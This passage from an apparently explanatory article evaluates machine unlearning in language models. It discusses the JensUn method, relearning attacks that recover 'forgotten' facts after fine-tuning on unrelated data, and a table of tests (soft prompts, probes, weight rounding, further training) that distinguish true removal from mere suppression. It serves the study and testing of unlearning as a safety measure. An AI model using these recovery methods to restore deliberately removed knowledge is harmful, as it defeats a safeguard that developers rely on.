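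Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could erase the units permanently by setting their weights to zero. In the Wikipedia model, each article uses 100 of the 8,000 units in the pool, and different articles share units, so erasing one article would remove just over 1% of any other article's units on average. But if the articles' units are chosen at random, erasing about 55 articles would remove half of the pool. Permanent deletion would be practical in this model only for a small number of requests, unless the developer made the pool much larger. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source, and that choice may not match what people later ask to have deleted.

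### A claim of almost irreversible forgetting

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, make an unusually strong claim for a method that works on ordinary models. Their subtitle promises "almost irreversible forgetting". Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase such as "No idea". For each word of the phrase, it reduces the distance between the model's predictions P and a target distribution Q that puts all the probability on that word:

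JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is computed from KL, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Unlike the loss that gradient ascent maximizes, it always lies between 0 and log 2, so training can continue for a long time without pushing the model to extremes. A second term, also based on this divergence, keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

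Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 little-known historical facts, about subjects such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked each question in 15 different wordings, with and without other questions before it, and counted a fact as known if the model got it right even once. By this standard, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew 76% of the facts before unlearning and none afterwards. But JensUn is a form of refusal training, so this result shows only that the model no longer gives the answers.

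They then trained the unlearned models on 200 questions and answers about unrelated general knowledge. The table shows, for each length of unlearning, the percentage of forgotten facts that the model got right before and after this training. The last column compares the quality of the unlearned model's replies with the original's, where 0.5 means equally good.

| Method | 200 unlearning steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Reply quality, 2,000 steps |
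|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 → 51 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 6 → 8 | 14 → 24 | 10 → 26 | 0.15 |
| JensUn | 0 → 27 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 8 | 0.39 |

After 200 steps of JensUn, training on unrelated questions brought back 27 of the 100 facts. The model can't have learned about the Cod Wars from questions about geography or sports, and Singh and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess. The weights must therefore still have held many of the 27, which this shorter version of JensUn had suppressed but not removed.

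The result after 2,000 steps is more impressive, because only 8% of the facts came back and the model's replies were still fairly good. Gradient difference resisted relearning even better, but only after ruining the model. The 8% is harder to interpret, because retraining had made the model answer questions again, and with about 30 attempts at each fact, a model that knew none of them might still guess a few. Nobody has a copy of this Llama model that never read about these subjects, so there is no baseline. Questions about invented events would give at least a rough estimate of how often the model guesses right.

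Calculating a recovery rate in Deeb and Roger's sense would also require the original model's score after the same training, because the relearning also damaged the models' general quality. If the original model still scored 76%, then 27% would be a recovery rate of 36%, and 8% would be 11%. If the original fell to 50%, the rates would be 54% and 16%.

Singh and colleagues did not train on any of the forget set because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have it. That makes sense for studying attacks, but a tester who wants to know whether the weights still hold the facts can train on some of them and ask about the rest, as in Deeb and Roger's test. If the tester trained on, say, 80 of the facts, the remaining 20 would be a small sample, and facts about the same event may not be independent. Until JensUn passes a test like this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that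 long unlearning makes the answers much harder to bring back by training on unrelated material.

### Expected results for each kind of test

The table compares three situations: the weights no longer hold the knowledge, the weights hold it but the model doesn't normally express it, and the weights lack it but the test supplies it.

| Test | Removal | Suppression | Information injection |
|---|---|---|---|
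| Plain questions, with refusal allowed | Refuses or guesses about as often as the reference model | Often refuses, but may guess or give false answers | Right answers only if the question contains them |
| Choosing an answer, with no refusal allowed | Same accuracy as the reference model | Often higher accuracy, or lower if the model avoids the truth | Reference model also does well if the question gives the answer away |
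| Optimised prompt, scored on new questions | Gains no more than the reference model | Gains more, unless the search fails | Reference model gains as much |
| Soft prompt fitted to each answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer | Gives any answer the tester chooses, including false ones |
| Reading the activations | Probe does no better than on the reference model | Probe does better, unless the model never computes the answer | Probe does equally well on the reference model |
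| Removing directions or weights | No gain beyond the reference model's | Accuracy rises if the change removes the block | Accuracy rises because the choice of change carries the answers |
| Rounding the weights | No recovery | Recovery if the unlearning changes were small | Not possible, since rounding uses no outside information |
| Further training on unrelated text | No gain beyond the reference model's | Often a rapid return of the forgotten answers | Not expected unless the text contains or implies the answers |
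| Training on some forgotten facts, testing on others | Same accuracy as a reference model after the same training | Accuracy close to the original model's | Reference model also improves, because the facts are not independent |
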